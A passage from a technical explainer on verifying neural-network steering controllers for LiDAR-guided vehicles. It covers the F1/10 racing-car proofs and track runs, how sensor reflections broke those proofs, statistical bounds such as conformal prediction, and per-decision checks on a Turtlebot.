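Sasaki and colleagues reused all the benchmarks from 2025, and the list of solved and unsolved problems hardly changed. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach running two to four times faster on several problems. The controllers have at most five hidden layers, fewer than about a thousand neurons, and no more than 12 inputs. They all take the system's state directly as input, not a LiDAR scan.

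## What did the study of a LiDAR-driven racing car find?

Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove the safety of neural network controllers that steer a racing car by LiDAR, then used the same controllers to drive a real car. In their model of a hallway, they proved ten of twelve controllers safe. In the real hallway, most of the twelve drove well once the researchers had covered the shiny surfaces. With the surfaces uncovered, two controllers crashed in all ten of their runs, including one that the researchers had proved safe in the model.

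### A square track and a constant throttle

The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale racing car that can reach 40 miles per hour. Ivanov and colleagues held its throttle constant, which limits it to about 2.4 m/s, a jogging pace. The track is a square of hallways with only right turns. The network controls only the steering. It can steer up to 15 degrees either way and gives a new command ten times per second.

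The state consists of two position coordinates, the speed $v$ and the heading $\theta$. With the constants that Ivanov and colleagues measured, the equations of motion for a steering angle $\delta$ are

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot v = 1.633\,(2.4 - v), \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v\tan\delta}{0.45},$$

where a dot marks a rate of change and 0.45 m is the distance between the axles. The standard model also has a slip angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. Ivanov and colleagues set it to zero because most verification tools can't handle the arctangent in its formula. That formula gives 7.6 degrees at full steering, which isn't negligible, but they saw no significant difference in the model's predictions.

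At top speed and full steering, the car's heading changes by about 82 degrees per second. A 90-degree turn therefore takes at least 1.1 seconds, or 11 commands, so a few bad scans in a row can ruin the turn.

Most of the controllers use 21 of the scanner's 1,081 rays. These are 11.5 degrees apart, so at a distance of 3 m the gap between neighbouring rays is 60 cm. That is no problem in a model that contains only long walls, but in a real hallway the controller could miss a chair leg between two rays.

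Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out commands in simulation and adjusts the network to collect more reward. They used two methods, DDPG and TD3. DDPG trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward a command will eventually bring. TD3 refines DDPG by using two critics to make training more stable.

Each tick without a crash earned 10 points, and a crash lost 100. The program also subtracted $0.05\,\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the steering angle, to encourage smooth steering, because smooth controllers are easier to verify. With $\delta$ in degrees, the penalty for full steering was 11.25 points, more than the 10 points earned for a safe tick. Ivanov and colleagues dropped this penalty in the turns to keep training from settling on a poor solution.

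### Ten proofs, and most of an eleventh

The car starts somewhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway and drives for 7 seconds, through the first turn and roughly to the middle of the next hallway. The goal is to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall.

Ivanov and colleagues used their own tool, Verisig, because they could not encode the LiDAR model in the other tools. They divided the starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide and, if the proof failed, tried 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm. They gave up on a controller if the proof for the 0.1 cm pieces was still unfinished after ten hours.

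The study tested 16 networks, all with two hidden layers. The last column below is the average time per piece multiplied by the number of pieces that cover 20 cm.

| Training | Neurons per layer | Rays | Networks verified | Width of pieces (cm) | Processor hours for the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 115 and 63 |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 | 453 to 466 |
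| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 | 53 to 96 |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 | 151 to 255 |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1, except for 2 of 100 pieces | 0.2 | 331 |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 | 61 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| TD3 | 128 | 61 | 0 of 1 | – | – |

In their 2019 preprint, Ivanov and colleagues verified seven of the twelve networks with 21 rays. The version published in 2020 adds three, all with 128 neurons per layer. Verification failed when Verisig's over-approximations became too large or the computation took too long, and none of the failures is a counterexample.

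Verifying the network with 41 rays took 11,915 seconds per piece on average. For 100 pieces, that is about two weeks on a single processor core. The actual wait was shorter because the machine had 80 cores and could work on many pieces at once. Ivanov and colleagues stopped two of the pieces after 24 hours without a result, which leaves two gaps of 2 mm each in the certified range. The 41-ray scan was the largest they could handle, and it has less than 4 per cent of the scanner's rays.

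Verisig followed an average of between 1.3 and 3.0 paths per piece with 21 rays, and 2.1 with 41. These averages do not show the exponential growth in paths that Ivanov and colleagues expect from extra rays near corners. But the 41-ray proof used narrow pieces, which leave less doubt about which wall a ray hits, and the two unfinished pieces may be the ones with many paths.

Ivanov and colleagues report that analysing the network took roughly 10 per cent of the verification time. They measured 8 to 12 per cent for the smaller networks with 21 rays and 17 to 20 per cent for the larger ones. The rest of the time went into analysing the car's motion and the LiDAR model. Analysing the network faster, with equally tight bounds, would therefore have saved at most a fifth of the time.

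Tighter bounds can save more time because they also leave fewer possible positions and walls to consider at later ticks. That may explain the large speedup that Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) reported in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* after they replaced the differential equations for the neurons with Taylor models. On one of the networks with 64 neurons per layer and 21 rays, each of the 40 pieces took less than an hour, whereas some had taken the original Verisig more than a day.

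### How much the proofs cover

The starting states proved safe form a line 20 cm long. Only the car's sideways position varies, while its heading, speed and position along the hallway each have one fixed starting value. The proof doesn't cover a car that starts a tenth of a degree off the hallway's direction, even if that car would drive safely.

The proof also covers only one of the four turns. Repeating it for the next side of the square would not cover a car that enters that hallway at full speed and at a slight angle, because the starting set includes no such car.

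In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues gave each piece of track a starting set that contains every state in which the car can leave the previous piece. They trained new controllers and proved that the simulated car can drive any sequence of straights and four kinds of turns.

In the study's starting set, the car is already moving at 2.4 m/s. The set apparently covers an area about 10 cm wide and 25 cm long, with headings that vary by less than half a degree. The researchers had to split it into 1,000 pieces for each kind of turn, and each piece took 6 to 12 hours on average to verify. All four kinds of turn together took about 36,500 processor hours, or 19 days if all 80 cores of their machine were busy throughout. They did not test these controllers on a real car.

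### Two hundred and forty runs in a real hallway

For the track experiments in the original study, Ivanov and colleagues used a hallway with the same dimensions as the one in their model. They first checked the scanner with the car stationary at a known position. Excluding reflected rays, more than 90 per cent of the readings were within 5 cm of the model's prediction. They attributed the larger errors to mistakes in measuring the car's heading.

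Each of the twelve controllers that used 21 LiDAR rays then drove the car in ten 7-second runs with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered, and in ten more with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Training | Neurons per layer | Controller | Width of pieces in the proof (cm) | Safe runs of 10, surfaces covered | Safe runs of 10, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
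| DDPG | 64 | 1 | 0.2 | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG | 64 | 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG | 64 | 3 | not verified | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 | 0.2 | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG | 128 | 3 | not verified | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 | 64 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 |
| TD3 | 64 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 64 | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 | 128 | 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 5 |
| TD3 | 128 | 3 | 0.5 | 9 | 9 |

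With the surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the LiDAR model is fairly accurate without reflections and that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving. The runs support the first claim but not the second, because the unverified controllers did no worse than the verified ones. The ten verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs, and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20.

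The safe runs do not confirm the proved property either. On the track, a car that passed 10 cm from a wall counted as safe, although the proof rules out anything closer than 30 cm. The proof also may not apply to any of these runs. It assumes exact LiDAR readings and an exact starting heading, but up to two of the 21 rays in a typical scan may have been off by more than 5 cm, and nobody can set a car down at exactly the right heading.

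With the surfaces uncovered, the number of safe runs fell to 72. Most of the drop came from the DDPG controllers, whose safe runs fell from 54 to 22 out of 60. The TD3 controllers went from 55 to 50.

The published count of 5 safe runs for the second TD3 controller with 128 neurons per layer is in doubt. The 2019 preprint gives 9, for totals of 54 out of 60 for TD3 and 76 out of 120 overall, and the published version does not explain the change. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), who reused the recordings in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, also list this controller as safe in 90 per cent of its real runs.

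### Did the proof predict anything?

In the uncovered hallway, the verified controllers had 64 safe runs out of 100, and the unverified ones had 8 out of 20. This difference mostly reflects the training method, because all six TD3 controllers passed the proof. Among the DDPG controllers, the four verified ones had 0, 2, 8 and 4 safe runs (35 per cent), and the two unverified ones had 8 and 0 (40 per cent).

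The mismatch was even greater in the preprint, where the only two verified DDPG controllers had 0 and 2 safe runs, while two of the four unverified ones had 8 each. One of the controllers with 8 safe runs has since been verified, and its track results have not changed.

Ivanov and colleagues also suggest that the width of the pieces indicates how sensitive a network is. A network that needs narrower pieces reacts more strongly to small changes in its input, so one would expect it to perform worse with a real scanner. Their examples are two DDPG controllers that needed 0.2 cm pieces. In simulation, the controllers' paths varied drastically with the car's starting position, and on the track one had no safe runs and the other had four.

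The full table gives this idea little support. The networks verified with 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 52 of 70 uncovered runs, and those that needed 0.2 cm pieces were safe in 12 of 30. But the training method could again explain the difference, because all six TD3 controllers were verified with 0.5 cm pieces. Only one DDPG controller was, and it had 2 safe runs, fewer than the DDPG average.

Ten runs per controller are too few to rank most of the individual controllers. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is 44 to 97 per cent for a controller with 8 safe runs out of 10, and 12 to 74 per cent for one with 4. The results also can't rule out a modest benefit from verification, especially with only two unverified controllers to compare.

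The difference between the training methods is clearer. The TD3 controller had more safe runs in the uncovered hallway in 34 of the 36 possible pairings of a DDPG controller with a TD3 controller. With the preprint's figure of 9 safe runs, TD3 would have more in all 36. That is good evidence of a difference between these two sets of networks in this hallway, but six networks per method are too few to say much about DDPG and TD3 in general.

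### Walls that read as open space

Ivanov and colleagues attributed the crashes to LiDAR faults, even in the covered hallway, where they could not eliminate every reflection. A matt wall scatters some of the laser's light back to the scanner. A shiny surface can reflect the beam away like a mirror, so the scanner registers nothing in that direction. The car then receives the maximum reading of 5 m, even if the wall is only 1 m away.

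This error is far larger than the 5 cm differences in the accuracy check. In the simulated hallways, a long reading always meant open space, so a controller trained there may mistake a run of missing rays for an opening and steer towards it, or turn too late because the far wall seems to be missing.

The evidence for this explanation is good. Covering the surfaces prevented most of the crashes, and it changed the scans without changing the networks, the car or the shape of the hallway. The scans recorded from crashes also show the false gaps.

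Ivanov and colleagues then reproduced the effect in simulation. For each of four controllers, they removed five rays at random around the turn, which resembled the pattern in one of the recorded crashes.

| Controller | Safe in simulation with five missing rays | Safe on the uncovered track |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
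| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

The simulated results separate the two DDPG controllers from the two TD3 controllers, as the track results did. The percentages don't match closely, but ten runs are too few to expect them to. Ivanov and colleagues chose the fault pattern after seeing the crashes, so a stronger test would be to predict the results for controllers or hallways they hadn't used to choose it.

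All four of these controllers had passed verification, but the proof applies only to scans that the formulas for the walls can produce. With five rays missing, the network receives a scan outside that set and may give a command that the proof does not account for. The crashes therefore show that the scanner model, one of the six entries of a complete certificate, was wrong for the uncovered hallway, not that there was an error in Verisig or the mathematics.

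Ivanov and colleagues could not solve the problem by including missing rays in the simulated training and then verifying the resulting network against them. No controller they trained withstood these faults, even though they varied the starting positions and added measurement noise. They attribute this to the size of the jump between a correct reading and a missing one, and suggest other types of network, including recurrent ones, which keep a memory of earlier scans and might detect that a wall has suddenly disappeared from the scan.

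Later researchers kept the car and its 21 rays but modeled the scanner differently. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds random noise to every ray. Waite and colleagues train a classifier on the recorded runs to predict which rays will go missing.

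## How can sensor noise and faults be included in the guarantee?

The racing car crashed in the uncovered hallway after receiving scans that were not included in its safety proof. Researchers can include more scans by letting every measured distance be wrong by up to $e$ metres and proving that the vehicle stays safe whatever the errors are. This works for small errors, but a reflected ray can be off by several metres. For faults of that size, researchers measure how often and how badly the sensor errs, and most then accept a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability.

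### Every ray may err by up to e

Take the corridor robot with the prompt motor again. At a distance $d$ from the wall its reading is now $d + v$, where the error $v$ lies between $-e$ and $e$ and can change at every tick. Readings that are too long are the dangerous ones, because they make the robot drive further. In the worst case the next distance is

$$d' = d - \max(0,\ 0.5(d+e) - 1).$$

For any $d$ above $2 - e$, this equals $0.5d + 1 - 0.5e$, which is also above $2 - e$. So a robot that starts further away than $2 - e$ never gets closer than that. With errors of up to 5 cm, it stays at least 1.95 m from the wall instead of 2 m. The forward tools can treat a whole scan the same way, by adding the interval $[-e, e]$ to every ray.

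Now suppose the wall is shiny and the scanner reports 10 m whenever no light returns. At 3 m from the wall the error is 7 m, so the robot drives 4 m and hits the wall. The guaranteed distance $2 - e$ already reaches zero at $e = 2$ m. In the real hallway, a wall 1 m away could read as 5 m, so $e$ would have to be 4 m for all 21 rays at once. An error bound that large allows almost any scan, including one from a hallway that turns the other way.

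One could instead assume that at most five of the 21 rays go missing. Even if the same rays stay missing for the whole drive, there are 20,349 possible sets of five. Checking them all takes computing time, but the main obstacle is that the controllers may not be safe. In simulations by Ivanov and colleagues, all four controllers tested with five missing rays crashed in some runs. No verifier can prove these controllers safe for every pattern of five missing rays, though one can still ask how often they crash.

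### The safe set when the position estimate is wrong

The worst-case approach suits errors with a known, modest limit. For example, many vehicles estimate their state from the scan and then compute a command from that estimate, which might never be off by more than 10 cm. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compute the safe starting states for such vehicles in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*.

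In their method, the controller $\pi$ receives the estimate $x + e$ instead of the true state $x$. Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside one. The *value function* $V(x,t)$ is the smallest $l$ that the vehicle will meet between time $t$ and the horizon $T$ if the estimation errors $e$ and any outside disturbances $w$, such as gusts of wind, are as harmful as possible. The safe starting states are those with a positive value at the start. At the horizon $V(x,T) = l(x)$, and from there one solves backward in time:

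$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H,\ \ l - V\right\} = 0, \qquad H = \min_{w,\,e}\ \nabla V \cdot f(x,\ \pi(x+e),\ w).$$

The *Hamiltonian* $H$ is the rate at which the worst error and disturbance push the vehicle toward lower values. The term $l - V$ keeps the value from exceeding the vehicle's current distance from the obstacles.

$H$ is hard to compute because the minimum is taken over errors that pass through the controller. For a simple controller, Lin and colleagues compute it exactly. For a neural network, they use a network verifier to bound the commands that the possible estimates can produce, and assume the worst command within those bounds. The result is still sound, but it may leave out some safe states. They apply the method to a taxiing aircraft that estimates its position from camera images, and to a rover steered by a neural network.

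Sun and colleagues define their safe set geometrically, from the floor plan and exact scans. The set of starts that stay safe despite sensor errors always lies inside it if both are computed exactly, because zero error is one of the allowed errors. With exact readings, the corridor robot with the slow motor is safe from any start below 10 m. If every reading may be 10 cm too long, a robot that starts at 9.5 m can be at 9.5, 9.5, 5.7, 1.9 and 0 m at successive ticks. Only starts below 9.5 m are now safe. The limit falls by 50 cm, five times the error, because the robot commands several moves that are too long before it can react to the first.

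The computed sets need not be nested in this way, because one method misses some safe states by using cells and the other by using command bounds. Standard Hamilton–Jacobi solvers also store $V$ on a grid over all state variables, so the memory and computation they need grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Lin and colleagues point out that one can always choose a bound large enough to contain every error that occurs in use, but a larger bound makes the safe set smaller. Choosing such a bound requires data on how large the errors are.

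### Fifty thousand simulated drives

The simplest way to use data is to estimate how badly a controller does on random drives, without proving anything about individual states. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* trains six new controllers for the racing car with 21 rays and simulates each with three scanner models. The first adds uniform random noise to the exact distances. The second removes five random rays for the whole drive. The third is a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to produce scans that resemble those recorded in the real hallway.

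They score each drive by $Z$, the required distance from the walls minus the smallest distance the car actually kept. A negative score is therefore good. The *value-at-risk* at level 0.9 is the score that 90 per cent of drives do not exceed. To get an upper bound on it from $N$ simulated drives, they sort the scores and read off a slightly higher percentile, raised by

$$c_N = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{\pi^2N^2}{3\delta}}.$$

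With $N = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $c_N$ is 0.016, so the bound is at about the 91.6th percentile of the scores. With fewer than about 900 drives, that percentile would exceed 100 and there would be no bound.

The guarantee is that, with at least 95 per cent confidence in the sample, at least 90 per cent of new drives from the same simulator score no worse than the bound. The other drives, up to 10 per cent, may be worse by any amount. The table gives the bounds in centimetres.

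| Controller | Training, neurons per layer | Noise only | Five missing rays | GAN scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DDPG, 64 | −9.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| 2 | TD3, 64 | −5.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 3 | DDPG, 128 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| 4 | DDPG, 64 | −9.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 5 | TD3, 128 | −6.7 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| 6 | TD3, 64 | −5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

All six controllers pass with noise alone, but none passes with either kind of fault. A positive bound here means that more than 8 per cent of the simulated drives came too close to a wall. Controller 1 narrowly has the best score with noise alone and the worst with GAN scans, so a ranking under mild noise is a poor guide to performance with faults.

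With five missing rays, controller 4 has the best value-at-risk, but that doesn't measure how bad the worst tenth of scores are. The *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average of that tenth, is worse for controller 4 (10.6 cm) than for controller 6 (7.8 cm). With GAN scans, controller 6 is better than controller 4 on both measures.

To check the scanner models, the researchers compared the controllers' commands on each model's simulated scans with their commands on real scans. The GAN came closest for all six controllers, while removing random rays was hardly more realistic than noise alone. But the comparison covered only the first three seconds of each drive, on the straight, and left out the turn, which is the difficult part.

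### Predicting which rays go missing

A metal door frame in a hallway stays in one place and deflects the beam at certain angles, so the car's position and heading largely determine which rays go missing. The reflections are therefore not random in the way the five-ray model assumes. Waite and colleagues use this dependence on position and heading to include the faults in an ordinary proof.

The model computes the exact scan from the wall formulas and passes it, with the car's position and heading, to a classifier. For each of the 21 rays, the classifier decides whether the ray goes missing, and if so, the model replaces the distance with the scanner's maximum range. A GAN would suit the verifier less well because its output changes continuously, whereas a yes-or-no decision lets the distance jump. A GAN that has to produce 1 m at one heading and 5 m at the next also produces every distance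 in between, and the verifier has to allow for all of them.

The training data were 115 recorded drives containing only scans, so Waite and colleagues estimated the car's position with a *particle filter*, which follows many guesses and keeps those that best match the scans. They marked a ray as missing wherever the real reading differed too much from the exact one. The smallest classifier got every ray right in 61 per cent of the scans, and the largest in all of them. These figures come from the training data, because there were too few drives to set some aside for testing.

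They also trained a *denoiser*, a small network that cleans up a faulty scan before it reaches the controller. With a classifier that got 87 per cent of the scans right, Verisig proved that the car completes the turn without crashing from every point on a 20 cm line, for one heading and speed. The proof split the line into 8,236 pieces, most of them a fortieth of a millimetre wide. Each piece took about three hours, for a total of about 24,600 processor hours, several hundred times as long as the proof for the same controller with a perfect scanner.

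This certificate is not probabilistic. It covers every start on the line, but only if the car's rays go missing exactly where the classifier predicts, and there is no bound on how often the classifier is wrong on a new drive. Waite and colleagues compared simulated and real drives without the denoiser, which they did not test on the real car. The share of safe drives was similar for most of the twelve original controllers, but one DDPG controller with 128 neurons per layer was safe in 88 per cent of simulated drives and only 4 of 10 real ones. The simulated figure was also 88 per cent with the classifier that scored perfectly on the training scans.

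### A bound from sampled errors

*Conformal prediction* turns measured errors into a bound with a known failure rate, and it needs no model of what causes them. Suppose we have measured $n$ errors and want a bound for the next one. If the next error arises in the same way as the others, then in a sorted list of all $n + 1$ errors it is equally likely to take any place. As the bound, we choose the measured error of rank

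$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The new error exceeds it only by landing in one of the top $n + 1 - k$ places, which has a probability of at most $\alpha$. With $n = 199$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 190. The new error exceeds the 190th only if it takes one of the top ten of 200 places, and the chance of that is 5 per cent.

The shape of the error distribution doesn't matter, but the sample must be large enough. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the minimum is 19 errors. With only 18, the formula still uses the 19th, which doesn't exist, so there is no finite bound.

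The 5 per cent is an average over all the samples one might have drawn. With a sample of 199 errors, the bound's true failure rate varies from sample to sample around 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The value-at-risk guarantee avoids this averaging by stating its confidence in the sample separately.

The error bound must hold for a whole drive. Suppose the drive has 70 time steps and we compute a separate bound for each. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, a rule called the *union bound*. To keep the total to 5 per cent, we can allow each bound a failure probability of 0.05/70, or one in 1,400. Computing bounds this reliable takes at least 1,399 measured drives. With exactly 1,399, the bound at each step is the largest error measured at that step.

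We can avoid this by scoring each drive by its largest error and applying the rank formula to these scores. With 199 drives, the errors in a new drive stay within the 190th smallest score at all 70 steps with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The errors within a drive may depend on each other in any way, because each drive contributes only one score. The drawback is that a single large error sets the bound for all 70 steps.

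### A small controller in place of a large one

A controller that reads camera images or full scans may have thousands of inputs, too many for a closed-loop verifier. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) use conformal prediction to avoid verifying such a controller. They train a small network to imitate the controller, using only the vehicle's state as input. The training also limits the small network's *Lipschitz constant* (the fastest rate at which its output can change with its input), because smoother networks lead to tighter reachable sets.

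They then run both controllers from the same random starting states and record the greatest distance between the two trajectories of each pair. The rank formula turns these distances into a bound $\bar\beta$ with the guarantee

$$\Pr_{s_0 \sim D_0}\left[\ \max_{t \le T}\ \lVert \varphi_{\text{large}}(s_0,t) - \varphi_{\text{small}}(s_0,t) \rVert_1 \le \bar\beta\ \right] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\varphi$ is the state at time $t$ and $D_0$ is the distribution of starting states. If the small controller provably stays 40 cm from every wall and $\bar\beta$ is 10 cm, the large one stays at least 30 cm away with a probability of at least $1 - \alpha$.

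In a second version, Geng and colleagues bound the difference between the two networks' commands and add that range to the command at every tick. The margin then starts at zero and grows as the vehicle moves, whereas the first version adds the full margin from the start, when both vehicles are still in the same place. The second version can be better over a short horizon and worse over a long one. If the small network imitates the large one poorly, they can train several small networks, each for a part of the starting set.

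The method was tested on three standard control tasks with camera images, not on a LiDAR-driven vehicle. It assumes that each state produces exactly one image or scan. This assumption fails if a ray goes missing on one pass and returns on the next.

The certificate's probability also covers the choice of starting state, which is drawn at random from the set, in practice uniformly. If a robot may start anywhere on a 20 cm line and always crashes from one particular centimetre of it, 95 per cent of the starts can be safe and the guarantee can still be true. An ordinary reachability proof would fail on that centimetre. Dividing the line into 20 pieces and sampling each one separately would reveal the unsafe centimetre, but would need 20 times as many drives.

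### Separate bounds for separate places

Perception errors usually vary by location. For example, a car's position estimate might be accurate to within 2 cm on a straight and 20 cm near a corner. A single error bound would have to be 20 cm, so the reachable sets would grow quickly from the first time step and already be large when the car reached the corner. Separate bounds for the straight and the corner would keep the sets small until then.

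A bound that changes with time achieves much of this, but drives don't all reach the corner at the same moment. If the starting positions are spread over 1 m and the car drives at 2.4 m/s, arrival times differ by 0.4 seconds, so the large bound must cover about four extra ticks.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore divide the state space into regions. They score each drive by its largest error within a region and apply the rank formula to each region separately. The permitted failure rates of all regions must add up to $\alpha$. During the reachability analysis, the tool adds the error range of whichever region the vehicle is in.

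Using more regions makes the bound in each one more conservative. With 1,000 drives, the 5 per cent bound is the 50th-largest score if there is a single region, but the fifth-largest score in each region if nine regions share the 5 per cent equally. More regions help only if the errors differ enough between them to offset this added conservatism.

The cuts also have to be in the right places. On Mountain Car with blurred camera images, the largest reachable set was 0.23 wide with four equal regions and 0.52 wide with five. Searching for better cuts reduced the five-region width to 0.16. The search prioritises low bounds in places the car visits often and early, because early errors have the most time to grow. It needs its own data, since drives used to choose the cuts can't be used again to set the bounds.

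Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) apply the method to the racing car in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. A convolutional network, which passes small filters along its input, reads the 21 rays. Together with a particle filter, it estimates how far the car's position and heading are from a planned path. This time the controller is a fixed rule instead of a neural network. It steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the combined position and heading error.

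The study simulated 4,000 drives of five seconds each, from random positions in an area of 0.2 by 1 m. A quarter of the drives were used to choose the regions, a quarter to set the bounds, and half to test them. For a random start and random perception errors, the car has a guaranteed probability of at least 95 per cent of staying inside the computed sets at all 50 time steps.

| Bounds | Closest verified distance to a wall (cm) | Total area of the sets (m²) | Test drives within the bounds | Computing time (hours) |
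|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 regions | 16.6 | 2.596 | 97.1% | 226 |
| 8 regions | 21.1 | 2.469 | 97.4% | 211 |
| 9 regions | 21.0 | 2.456 | 97.5% | 213 |
| By time, 200 drives for tuning | 19.8 | 2.469 | 94.6% | 196 |
| By time, 300 drives for tuning | 20.0 | 2.479 | 94.7% | 198 |

For the racing car, the regions gain about 1 cm of verified distance over the best time-based bounds, and the sets are almost the same size. The gain was larger on Mountain Car, where the sets were 21 per cent smaller in total, though the analysis took five times as long. This is probably because the racing car drives at a nearly constant speed, so the time almost determines its position, whereas the mountain car rolls back and forth and passes the same place at different times.

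On Mountain Car, much of the extra time comes from sets that cross a border between regions, because the tool must follow each side separately. For the racing car, the abrupt steering causes most of the splits. When there are too many branches, Geng and colleagues group similar ones and enclose each group in one larger set. With at most 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours and verified a distance of 9 cm. With at most 50, it took 74 hours and verified 20 cm. Allowing more than 100 did not increase the distance further.

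All of these drives were simulated, and Geng and colleagues do not describe adding reflections to the scans. The errors therefore seem to come from the network and the filter, not from the faults that made the real car crash.

### When the next drive is different

Every statistical guarantee in this section assumes that new drives come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. That assumption can easily fail. In the real hallway, uncovering the reflective surfaces cut the number of safe runs from 109 to 72 out of 120. A guarantee of 80 per cent safe runs, based only on samples from the covered hallway, would have been wrong after the surfaces were uncovered. The failure rate can rise by as much as the two distributions differ, and here they differed by at least about 30 percentage points.

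Extending the guarantee to a new building is hard because even a thousand drives in one building are only a single sample of how buildings vary. Promising 95 per cent safety in a new building would require drives from at least 19 buildings, chosen in the same way as the new one. Waite and colleagues' 2023 classifier addresses a narrower case, in which the new place has the same layout but different surfaces. The wall formulas then stay valid, and only the classifier and the denoiser need retraining, though this still requires recordings from the new place and a new proof.

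Weather raises the same problem, because rain and fog can send a beam back early and make the readings too short. The Mountain Car tests come closest to such a change. The researchers trained the perception network on images with varying contrast, then tested it on blurred ones. The bounds held for about 95 per cent of the test drives, even though the blurred images were unfamiliar to the network. But the researchers had set those bounds using drives with the same blur. Bounds set on sharp images would not have been guaranteed to hold on blurred ones.

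Changing the controller can invalidate an error bound even if nothing else changes. A new controller that takes corners more tightly drives the car through places the old one never reached, where the errors may be larger. Waite and colleagues therefore require the sampled runs to come from the controller being tested, so each retrained controller needs new runs. They leave for future work both the use of data from a different controller and the transfer of a guarantee from simulation to a real vehicle.

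A worst-case bound like that of Lin and colleagues does not depend on how often errors occur. It holds in a new building, and even when an attacker chooses the errors, as long as none of them exceeds the limit. But reflections cause errors larger than any limit small enough to be useful.

To carry a risk estimate from one system to another, the study of the six controllers proves that the risk in the new system is at most the risk in the old one plus $\Delta$, the greatest distance between matching trajectories of the two. For the step from five missing rays to GAN scans, the greatest observed distance was 2.6 to 2.9 m, depending on the controller, in a hallway 1.5 m wide. A tighter version, which uses the average of the worst tenth of these distances, gives risk bounds of 1.6 to 2.5 m, whereas the directly estimated risks were 10 to 18 cm. The bounds are correct but too loose to certify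 anything. The tighter version also requires drives in the new system, and the researchers note that those drives could be used to estimate its risk directly.

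## Can smaller checks do part of the work?

Proving that the racing car gets through a single turn took between 53 and about 24,600 processor hours, depending on the network and the scanner model. Some researchers avoid following the vehicle through a whole drive by checking only one decision of the network, one piece of track, or the next moments of a drive already under way. Each check needs far less computing, but none directly proves which starting states are safe for the whole drive.

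### One decision at a time

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) checks networks that steer a Turtlebot, a wheeled robot about 14 by 18 cm, towards a target without a map. Each network takes nine inputs. Seven are distances along rays 30 degrees apart, with a range of 1 m, and the other two are the target's direction and distance. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons and three outputs, one per action. The actions are driving 5 cm forward, turning 30 degrees left on the spot and turning 30 degrees right on the spot, and the robot takes the one with the highest output.

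They asked the Marabou verifier whether the network can ever choose to drive into an obstacle straight ahead. Let $d_1, \dots, d_7$ be the readings in metres from left to right, so that $d_4$ is the front ray, and let $y_F, y_L, y_R$ be the outputs for forward, left and right. The verifier looks for inputs with

$$0.135 \le d_4 \le 0.185, \qquad 0.2 \le d_i \le 1 \ \text{ for } i \ne 4, \qquad y_F > y_L, \qquad y_F > y_R.$$

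The target may lie in any direction, at least 0.2 away on the network's input scale. The scanner sits in the middle of the robot, whose size rules out readings below 13.5 cm, so a 5 cm step from 18.5 cm leaves no space. The other rays read at least 20 cm, so the robot has room to turn instead. Any such inputs that Marabou finds are a counterexample. Two more queries put the obstacle on the ray to the left or right of the front one. The queries allow every scan within these limits, so they need no map and apply to any room.

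Finding an endless loop takes several decisions in a row. If the robot turns right and then left, it is back where it started and receives the same scan. The network is deterministic, so the robot will turn right and left forever. To find such loops, the verifier needs to know how the second scan depends on the first. Amir and colleagues made this easy by spacing the rays at exactly the turning angle. After a right turn, each ray points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before:

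$$(d_1, d_2, \dots, d_7) \ \to\ (d_2, \dots, d_7, d_8).$$

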